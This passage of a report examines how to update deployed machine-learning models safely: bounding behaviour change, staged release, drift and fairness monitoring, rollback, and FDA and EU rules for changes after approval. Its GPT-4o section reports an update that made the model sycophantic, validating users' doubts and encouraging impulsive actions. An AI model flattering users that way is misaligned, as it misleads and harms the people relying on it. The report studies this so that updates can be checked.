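Ordinary updates raised accuracy by 8.6 points over the frozen model, while CABA with the looser limit raised it by 4.1. CABA lost more than half of the improvement to prevent about one point of forgetting. If average accuracy matters most, this is a poor trade, because the 93.04% already includes the loss from forgetting. It could be worthwhile if the anchors were cases that must not change, such as emergency alarms.

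Ariq and Shahid did not estimate *K* or *r*, so their experiment tests the check on the anchors but not the wider guarantee. The experiment also provides little evidence about language models. They acknowledge both limitations. They did not compare CABA directly with Hoy and Celik's gate.

### How changes add up over several updates

Suppose an input is outside the scope of every update in a series. If the final model's decision on it differs from the original's, at least one update must have changed that decision. The share of such inputs whose decisions differ between the original and final models therefore can't exceed the sum of the shares changed by each update. This bound loosens quickly. With a 5% limit per update, it reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits the total.

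Usama and Qadir tested it by applying medical, legal, news and fact-editing updates one after another. The table shows the share of test questions that were outside all four scopes and on which the final model's decision differed from the original's.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Limit from adding up the anchored updates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
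| Limit from comparing the final anchored model directly with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The direct comparison gives a much tighter limit because it counts each question only once and ignores decisions that changed and then changed back. A developer who has kept the original model should use this comparison. But the four scopes together covered about 41% of the test traffic, and neither limit applies to that traffic. Each new scope removes more inputs from the guarantee, so a long series of updates could leave hardly any traffic protected.

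Certified regions have the opposite weakness, because they leave the model less and less room to learn. After each update, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a box of allowed weight values for the newest task and keep only the part that overlaps with the earlier boxes. If a weight may lie between 0.4 and 0.6 for one task and between 0.5 and 0.8 for another, it must stay between 0.5 and 0.6. The accuracy limit for each task therefore never loosens. Stored examples can help the model keep learning, because they let the developer calculate a new box around the current weights.

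KL divergences can't simply be added. Ariq and Shahid instead bound how much the model's average reward per step can change over a task of *H* steps. If the divergence is at most *k* on every relevant input and rewards lie between 0 and 1, one update can change that average by at most

√(*Hk*/2).

These changes add up over successive updates. For a single decision and *k* = 0.05, each update could change the average by up to 0.16, so after seven updates the bound no longer limits the change. For a task with 100 steps, it sets no limit even after one update. Hoy and Celik give no bound for a series of updates. When they limited each update to 0.5 bits per token, the final model was 1.46 bits from the original.

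| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee needs | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared scope | Share of out-of-scope decisions that change | Test traffic like future traffic, not used to train or choose the models | Limits add up and cover less traffic |
| Certified region | Loss of accuracy on old tasks | Representative cases from each task, and a small enough network | Limits hold, but room to learn shrinks |
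| Hoy and Celik's gate | Average loss or change on anchor questions | Covers only the anchors | No overall limit |
| CABA | Largest KL divergence on any anchor | Anchors close to every protected input, and a known limit on how fast the divergence varies | Limits add up very quickly |

### Why a small change can still be bad or unfair

A limit on change measures an update against the incumbent's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose the incumbent is 60% accurate in one language and 90% accurate in the others. An update that improved accuracy in the weaker language would count as leakage unless the developer had put that language in the scope. If the language were in the scope, the leakage test would not cover it, so the update could make accuracy there worse and still pass. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend testing the intended changes separately, against correct answers.

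Low overall leakage, like low overall disagreement, can hide a large change in a small group. This happened when Usama and Qadir taught models 400 deliberately false facts. With anchoring, overall leakage was only 5.3% for Qwen and 7.3% for Llama, but the updates changed 89–90% of answers about closely related subjects that should have stayed the same.

Testing each cohort separately would reveal this, and would require knowing only who belongs to each cohort, not the correct answers. But for a cohort with 2% of traffic, even the 451-case test would require about 22,550 logged cases to find enough from that cohort.

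A certified region can protect a cohort if the developer sets an accuracy limit for it, but many individual decisions can still change as long as enough remain correct. CABA protects a cohort only if the anchors represent it, and may preserve poor treatment that the cohort already receives. Ariq and Shahid warn that such a gate must not stop a developer from correcting harmful behaviour, and say exceptions should be explicit and require a person's approval.

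## Monitoring a released update and withdrawing it

An updated model that passes every test can still fail in use, because the tests cover only the cases and measures its developer thought of. Developers therefore release updates in stages, monitor the results for each group, and keep the previous model ready to restore.

### Releasing an update in stages

In a shadow test, the candidate model runs in the background on live requests while users see only the current model's answers. The developer can measure how often the two models disagree on real traffic, and for which groups of users, without putting anyone at risk. But because users don't see the candidate's answers, the developer can't learn how they would react to them.

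The developer then gives the candidate to a small random share of users and compares their results with everyone else's. If the product has a million users, a 1% release reaches 10,000 people, but only about 200 from a cohort that makes up 2% of users. If each of them supplies one case, that is fewer than the 299 failure-free cases needed to show that a failure rate is below 1%. The developer can collect more cases by running this stage longer or by giving the candidate to a larger share of the cohort. A larger share gives an answer sooner but exposes more of the people a bad update is likely to harm.

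During the release, the developer should store the incumbent's weights together with the prompts, settings and software it ran with, and decide in advance which results would trigger switching back. Leaving a few percent of users on the incumbent also helps, because once everyone has the candidate, it is hard to tell whether a change in results comes from the update or from outside events.

Returning to an older version does not always help. Davis and colleagues note in their study of surgical risk scores that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, and that the model had to be temporarily disabled. The patients had changed, so an older version trained before the pandemic would probably have had the same problem.

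### When outcomes arrive late or groups are unlabelled

Developers can't check a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, recommends watching earlier signals in the meantime, such as changes in the input data, the predicted risks and the model's confidence. Developers still need to check these signals against real outcomes from time to time. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, the inputs and predicted risks of death will stay the same, but the predictions will be twice as high as they should be.

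Early signals can also raise needless alarms, because inputs can change without making the model less accurate. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) suggest also tracking outside causes, such as new clinical guidelines and data standards. They also point out that clinicians may notice a failing model before monitoring detects it, so hospitals need a way for them to report it.

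Once outcomes are known, the choice of performance measure can affect how much drift monitoring detects. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found more drift in a measure of calibration than in AUC, sensitivity or specificity. But models don't always drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no clear rise in calibration error over several years at two hospitals.

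If a developer doesn't know which group each user belongs to, it can compare results by characteristics it records, such as hospital, device, diagnosis or language. This can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because a group spread evenly across hospitals could get much worse results without changing the comparison between hospitals. A small sample of users labelled by group, as suggested earlier, would allow a more direct check.

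### When the model's advice changes the outcome

A model can appear to lose accuracy because people act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of a group of patients will be readmitted without extra help, so nurses phone them after discharge and only 15% return. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions falls from 1 to 0.75, and the model appears to overestimate the risk. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe what may be a real case at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where this ratio may have been falling in the last year of monitoring. The hospital could have been preventing more readmissions, or the model could have been losing calibration.

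An automatic update could undo the benefit. If it lowered the predicted risk to 15%, these patients might no longer qualify for a phone call, and readmissions could return to 20%. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* similarly warns that using T-MACS, a model for patients with possible heart problems, changes the relationship between the predictors and the outcome. A hospital should therefore record which patients got extra care because of a prediction. Where safe and ethical, it could also withhold the predictions for a small random group and measure the risk in that group.

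Changes in how people use a model can look like drift as well. Another Vanderbilt model flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In its first year, it typically flagged 19 patients for each true case, but the number jumped in February 2021, and the monthly median after that was 136. The hospital had started using the model for a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, the median was still only 22, so going back to an earlier version would not have solved the problem.

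### A detector for calibration drift

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, developed the detector that later triggered recalibration in the surgical study. It maintains a curve that estimates the current risk for patients with a given prediction:

log-odds of current risk = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of predicted risk).

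A perfectly calibrated model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The detector adjusts both numbers after each outcome. With *q* for the risk given by the curve, *y* for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and *η* for the step size, the basic adjustment is

new *a* = *a* + *η*(*y* − *q*),

new *b* = *b* + *η*(*y* − *q*) × (log-odds of predicted risk).

Suppose the curve gives a risk of 20% and *η* is 0.01. Each patient who has the event raises *a* by 0.008, and each patient who doesn't lowers it by 0.002. If 20% have the event, these changes cancel out. If only 10% do, *a* falls by an average of 0.001 per patient, and the curve gradually moves down. The Adam optimiser controls the step size.

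The detector then measures how far each prediction is from the curve. If the model predicts 20% and the curve gives 14%, the error is 6 points. An algorithm called Adwin (adaptive windowing) stores recent errors, splits them at different points in time, and compares the older ones with the newer ones. When the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older data. In simulations, the remaining cases came mostly from after the drift began, which makes them suitable for updating the model. The detector ignores improvements in calibration.

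In the surgical study, a separate detector for women would have had much less data than the one for all patients. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter. About 1% of all patients died within 30 days, and the rate was lower among women, so the quarterly data for a detector on the mortality model would have included fewer than 40 deaths among women.

Small cohorts cause the same difficulty when a system monitors a fixed number of patients at a time. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for COVID-19 patients in New York City. The models checked their calibration over a window of 2,000 patients, which moved forward 500 patients at a time, and updated whenever the error passed a threshold. They always outperformed the original versions, but a cohort that made up 2% of patients would supply only 40 of the 2,000 in each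 window.

### Auditing fairness by betting

A separate test can check whether a gap has opened between two groups. In the method of Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, an auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that a model treats the groups differently. To test equal opportunity in a clinical model, each round uses one person with the disease from group A and one from group B. *Y* is 1 if the model flags the person and 0 if it doesn't. The wealth then changes according to

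new wealth = (old wealth) × {1 + *λ*[*Y*(A) − *Y*(B)]}.

The auditor chooses each round's bet *λ* using only the results of earlier rounds. With *λ* = 0.5, the wealth rises by half if the model flags only the person from A, halves if it flags only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same true positive rate, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every round and raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

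Small gaps take much longer to detect. If the true positive rates are 80% and 60%, the best fixed bet is about 0.45, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 64 pairs. If the rates are 80% and 75%, it takes about 840 pairs. In practice, an auditor needs more pairs because it has to learn how to bet. The auditor can also ignore gaps below a tolerance by subtracting the tolerance from the difference and running two games, one for each direction. The alarm then sounds when the wealth in either game reaches 40.

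The audit can continue through updates without restarting. The limit on false alarms still holds if the gap is zero for every version. The auditor will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but might miss one that soon closes.

Chugg and colleagues tested this by switching from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds on US census data. They compared betting with an ordinary statistical test repeated on batches of data. The ordinary test gave far too many false alarms when it was not corrected for repetition. The corrected test was slower than betting, and its false alarm rate still sometimes exceeded the intended limit after the switch. They give the gap in the unfair model as about 1.1, but two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so it is hard to judge how difficult this test was.

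To monitor a release, a developer could use the same method to compare, within one cohort, people who have the candidate model with people who have the incumbent. This could reveal harm to the cohort even if results for other groups also got worse. The developer still can't test equal opportunity until it knows who has the disease, but an auditor can test demographic parity immediately because that test needs only the model's decisions.

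### Monitoring and updating in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) combined monitoring with updating, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Every 24 hours, their model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

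Their detector used a statistical test to check whether the model's outputs for recent patients came from the same distribution as its outputs for earlier patients, so it didn't need outcomes. They simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, with a window covering the latest 14 days. They found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with the earlier data, but they found one using the 14-day window in April 2020, during the first wave.

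They also found shifts when patients came from nursing homes, when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After the change in orders for one of these tests, AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. They detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

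Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best settings used 1,000 hospital stays for each test and data from the previous 60 days for updates, to allow for delays in recording outcomes. Longer training during each update caused forgetting. Fine-tuning on more data from community hospitals made the model worse at academic ones.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised AUC by 0.44 compared with a frozen model during the pandemic. That gain is hard to believe because AUC can't exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. Yet the base model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main disease groups they report. The study supports updating in response to shifts, but it gives no reliable estimate of the benefit. It also used past records, so doctors couldn't act on the predictions and change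 the outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had passed its tests, then had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

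Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the user results were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals so different from those the company intended.

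The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it measured user reactions, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had used as a reward signal. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training makes the model more flattering, and the A/B test counts the change as an improvement. A release test therefore needs some measures that training did not reward.

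OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

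OpenAI then said that deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, though these volunteers may not represent other users.

These were only promises, but OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with them. The problems with that model were found before release, so the case tests OpenAI's pre-release checks and not its ability to withdraw a model after release.

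### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A model can also abstain on cases unlike its training data and leave them to a person. Bilionis and colleagues tried this with their diabetes model. For each new week of a patient's data, they calculated its average distance from the most similar weeks in the training data. If the distance was above a threshold, the model gave no prediction and a clinician reviewed the case. They set the threshold to limit abstention to a small share of cases, such as 5%.

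A low overall abstention rate can still leave much of a small cohort without predictions. Out of 10,000 cases, a 5% limit allows 500 abstentions. If 100 of these fall in a cohort with 200 cases, half of that cohort gets no prediction. Small cohorts are at particular risk because the training data may contain few similar people.

The next table shows the share of participants for whom the model abstained in more than 10% of weeks.

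| Grouping | Higher share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | Lower income, 8.4% | Higher income, 5.3% |
| Caregiver's education | Less educated, 8.0% | More educated, 5.5% |
| Age | Younger, 7.9% | Older, 4.8% |
| Sex | Female, 6.8% | Male, 5.9% |

The paper's text says abstention affected boys more, but its figures show the opposite. The differences are also small. If half of the 496 participants came from lower-income households, the income difference would be about eight people. The study compares groups by background, not size, so it doesn't establish that small cohorts always get more abstentions.

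Letting the model abstain generally improved accuracy on the cases it still answered, but the effect on fairness varied. It narrowed the gaps between income groups in one dataset and widened the gap in true positive rate between age groups in another. Developers should monitor abstentions by group and include them when comparing results, because a model can appear fairer by declining cases it would have got wrong.

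### Monitoring the mechanisms behind refusals

Behavioural tests can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes also checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals survive each update. For example, if researchers had identified 50 features responsible for refusals, a developer could check them after every batch of training. This might take fewer resources than running thousands of prompts and might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the weights changed well before the safety score collapsed, which makes such early warning plausible.

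But an update can change what a feature represents, so a measurement designed for the incumbent may measure something else in the candidate. According to the Oxford paper, mature tools for tracking mechanisms through learning do not exist. Even perfect tracking of refusals would miss other failures, such as the loan model's bias and GPT-4o's flattery. For now, a change in an internal measurement is a good reason to run more behavioural tests, which are still needed when the measurement stays the same.

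### When restoring the old version is not enough

Restoring the weights does not remove the data a bad version has produced. If users gave thousands of flattering replies a thumbs-up, training the next candidate on those ratings could bring the flattery back. Developers should label each record with the model version that produced it, so they can exclude the affected data. The Oxford paper also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learned during deployment. If a bad version used in a hospital failed to refer patients for tests, the results those tests would have shown may be impossible to recover, even after the hospital restores the old version.

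Stored memory can cause a similar problem. OpenAI found that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so generally. If a chatbot saved mistaken conclusions about a user, the restored model could read them and rely on them. The developer may therefore need to correct the saved memories as well as restore the earlier weights.

Withdrawing an update is also a change for anyone who relies on the new version. In the earlier example of negative flips, withdrawing the candidate would remove 40 errors but bring back 50 others. Other software may depend on the new answers, and users may have built their work around a skill that the old model lacks. If the harm is limited to one function, disabling that function may be better than restoring the old model.

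Sometimes the people who notice a problem can't restore or repair the model themselves. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that hospitals using proprietary models may not have permission to recalibrate or retrain them. Hospitals may have to pause a model while they wait for its owner to act, and clinicians then need another way to get the information it provided.

Very frequent updates make it harder to choose a version to restore. OpenAI took about two days after completing the release to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. At Cursor's fastest pace, it would have released about nine more versions in that time, each trained partly on reactions to the one before. The latest stored version might have the same fault. A developer should therefore also keep an older, thoroughly tested version and check that it still works with current data and software.

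## Rules for changing a model after approval

Chatbot developers can usually release or withdraw an update on their own authority, but medical device makers often can't, because a regulator has authorised one particular version of the device. The US and the EU both let developers avoid a full reassessment of some later updates if they describe the changes, and how they will test them, before the first version goes on sale.

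### The US plan for future changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including diagnostic software. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. Under a law passed in December 2022, a maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and how the maker will validate each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

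The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the agency's current advice on plans for AI devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new application. This edition, from August 2025, replaced one from December 2024, in which the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

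1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It gives the expected frequency of updates, and it states whether software or people will carry them out and whether every copy of the device will get the same one.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance.
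3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and the cumulative effect of making all of them.

A plan can cover continuous learning, in which software updates the model without human involvement. The FDA suggests that makers set boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency early.

The maker should compare each updated version with both the original and the version just before it. If an update fails its tests, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. But if the maker finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it may test again. Retesting makes sense after a real technical fault, but a maker that retested often could eventually pass by luck.

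The guidance is only advice, but makers must follow an authorised plan. Releasing an update that departs from the plan would generally break the law, and the FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction. Another rule limits bio-creep between products. A maker can get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, but must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one updated later under a plan.

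### What falls outside a plan

A plan can't cover changes to what a device is for. It can cover retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, or support for a new scanner that produces the same kind of image. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a device monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

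Another hypothetical device recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition, but the maker uses a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The update therefore needs a new application, even though the plan lists it. Changes to the plan generally need a new application too, so a maker that finds a better test after authorisation may have to go back to the FDA before relying on it.

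### What the FDA asks about subgroups

In the December 2024 text, the FDA asks for training and test data that represent the people the device is for, by characteristics such as race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, and by combinations of these. An appendix lists questions for makers to consider, including which high-risk groups they will test, how they will notice changes in a group's results after release, and what they will do if they discover a high-risk group they hadn't recognised. The list also covers how they will disclose known biases and whether they will have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

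The FDA does not set a maximum performance loss for any group, a minimum number of test cases, or a rule for deciding which groups to include, so manufacturers make these choices in their plans. FDA reviewers can ask for changes to a plan, and if they remain dissatisfied, the agency may authorise the device without it.

A plan can include improvements for one group, but the maker has to list them. In another of the FDA's examples, retraining makes an ultrasound device work better for some of the children it already serves. The maker needs a new application to advertise this improvement because it was not in the plan.

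The FDA Group, which publishes an industry newsletter, reports that the FDA removed references to Biden-era AI policy when it updated the guidance. The December 2024 text took a longer list of characteristics, including disability and national origin, from one such policy, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Makers should therefore check the current wording on subgroups.

### Retraining in practice, and generative AI

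Wu, Wu and colleagues found in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) that fewer than 2% of the FDA-authorised AI devices they studied reported an update that retrained the model on new data. The true share could be higher, since makers don't have to apply for authorisation of every small change. The study also supports caution about retraining, because a model that detects collapsed lungs improved at new hospitals after being retrained on their data but got worse at the original one.

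Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan because its output is open-ended. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes a framework that rates risk on two scales: how strongly the software directs its user or acts by itself, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* says the FDA suggests assessing a device's competence before sale, with benchmarks and clinical confirmation, and then monitoring it in proportion to its risk.

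Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, including some about master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device makers can refer to in their own applications. This could help a maker that builds on another company's language model and can't see how that company trained or updated it. The FDA paper states that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposed policy. Comments close on 19 October 2026.

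Local fine-tuning raises another unsettled question. In a petition described by the FDA Group, Mosaic Clinical Technologies asks whether a model that interprets both images and text needs authorisation if its seller expects customers to fine-tune it later on their own institutions' data. After fine-tuning, each hospital could have a different version, and a single test before sale would not cover them all.

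### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in hiring and lending, to show before sale that their systems meet the Act's requirements. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

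Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The wording does not make clear whether the exemption covers a model that its provider retrains by hand every three months. Even if it does not, retraining that the provider planned is probably not a substantial modification under the definition in Article 3(23).

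For systems that continue to learn, Article 15(4) also requires providers to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The earlier hospital example, in which patients the model didn't refer never got a diagnosis, is a feedback loop of this kind. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25.

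The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on sale by then becomes subject to these duties only if its design later changes significantly, which an update can do.

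### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To compare results between groups, a developer may need data that EU law specially protects, such as ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation. (Age and sex are ordinary personal data.) Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider must meet several conditions:

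- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The provider secures the data, restricts access and reuse, and does not pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

Deleting the data is a problem when a model is updated regularly, because a later version can bring back a corrected bias and the provider needs group labels to notice. The provider could argue that its correction is not complete while updates continue, but the article does not settle this. Providers can also use such data legally with explicit consent, which would suit the volunteer samples suggested earlier.

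### When a modified general-purpose model needs new checks

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is large enough. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out how much that was, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk (the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models), and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

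Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so its threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on far less data than this can weaken a model's refusals, as described earlier. The Commission's test is a practical way to decide who has a provider's duties, but it doesn't measure whether an update has made a model less safe.

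For models with systemic risk, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, has triggers that depend on what has changed. A company that signs it agrees to update its risk assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training or access to new tools;
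- a material change in how people use the model;
- a serious incident or near miss;
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate.

If the company changed the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A large fall in refusals could count as a change in tendencies, but the Code sets no numerical threshold for a material change.

AI companies' own safety frameworks also set out which changes trigger an assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers each new frontier model, as well as smaller updates that bring an unexpected and significant increase in capability. It also covers changes in deployment, such as major new features, that make an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a further assessment when a later version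 has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports instead. Outsiders can easily check whether a company keeps to a schedule, but many updates can fall between two reports. At Cursor's fastest pace, six months would include about 880 versions.

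These triggers are mostly based on increases in capability. An update that weakens refusals or makes a model more flattering, as the GPT-4o update did, may not increase capability, so the triggers might not require a full reassessment. Companies also run other safety tests before a release, so such an update may still be checked.

### One update under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a model that warns hospital staff when adult patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its plan allows retraining every three months. Each update must raise overall sensitivity without increasing false alarms. The company must also show with 95% confidence that sensitivity has not fallen by more than 5 percentage points in any listed group.

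The company tests its first update on 2,000 patients with sepsis, including 100 Black women. Overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 84%, and false alarms don't increase. Among the Black women, the updated model catches four cases that the current model missed but misses six that the current model caught. The measured loss is 2 points, but the 95% confidence limit allows for a loss of about 7 points, so the update fails.

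In the US, the company would record the failure and keep the current model. If its plan had set a limit only for overall sensitivity, it could have released the same candidate without asking the FDA. If a repaired candidate passes on new cases, the company can release it and update the labelling. It would need a new application if it changed its definition of sepsis or wanted the model to cover children.

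In the EU, once the high-risk duties apply, the company would include the same plan in its technical documentation at the first assessment. An update that followed the plan would then probably not count as a substantial modification. The company would also need a lawful way to use data on ethnic origin. It would also have to deal with a feedback loop like the one in the readmission example, because early treatment can make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

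The company might still need approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation for an update that the AI Act exempts. The regulation requires a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, to approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance.

### Evidence that no accepted test yet supplies

Usama and Qadir argue that both the US plan and the EU exemption assume a developer can show that an update changed behaviour only where the developer declared it would. They know of no earlier method for showing this for language models. They propose declared change envelopes as a way to do it, but no update passed their test on open-ended chat.

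In its guidance, the US FDA arguably asks for less than they suggest. It wants makers to show that an updated device still meets the specifications the update wasn't meant to change, but a model can meet an accuracy specification even when many of its individual decisions change. The FDA asks makers only to consider whether they will rerun earlier patients' data and report clinically meaningful differences.

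Chakraborty points out that current FDA guidance also doesn't specify how makers should measure safety over time. In the simulation described earlier, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases rose from 0.08 to 0.28 on his scale, while AUC stayed at about 0.83. A plan that measured only AUC would have missed this increase. He proposes limits on calibration error, on harm in the worst cases, and on the harm that builds up from repeated poor decisions, though regulators would still have to decide what those limits should be.

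With generative models, it is also hard to decide whether an answer is correct. Clinicians can't read every note a model writes, so developers use other AI models as judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial systems that write medical notes. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In another evaluation, judges that gave pass-or-fail verdicts passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A plan that relied on such a judge could be unreliable even if its acceptance criteria were fixed in advance. The supplier might also update the judge's underlying model, which would change the test.

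### Whether to approve changes in advance

Supporters of advance approval can argue that if every retraining needed a new application, developers would retrain less often and patients would live with known errors for longer. Small groups could be harmed most. The diabetes model described earlier had its largest gaps by sex and by caregiver's education when its developers left it unchanged. A plan also makes the developer commit to a standard before seeing the results, and lets the regulator review one test procedure for many updates.

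The main objection is that the regulator approves an update that doesn't exist yet, and the developer then runs and judges the tests itself. If the plan leaves out a group, repeated updates can harm that group without breaking the plan. In the EU, providers of most high-risk systems outside product safety law carry out even the first assessment themselves, so nobody independent may have checked the plan.

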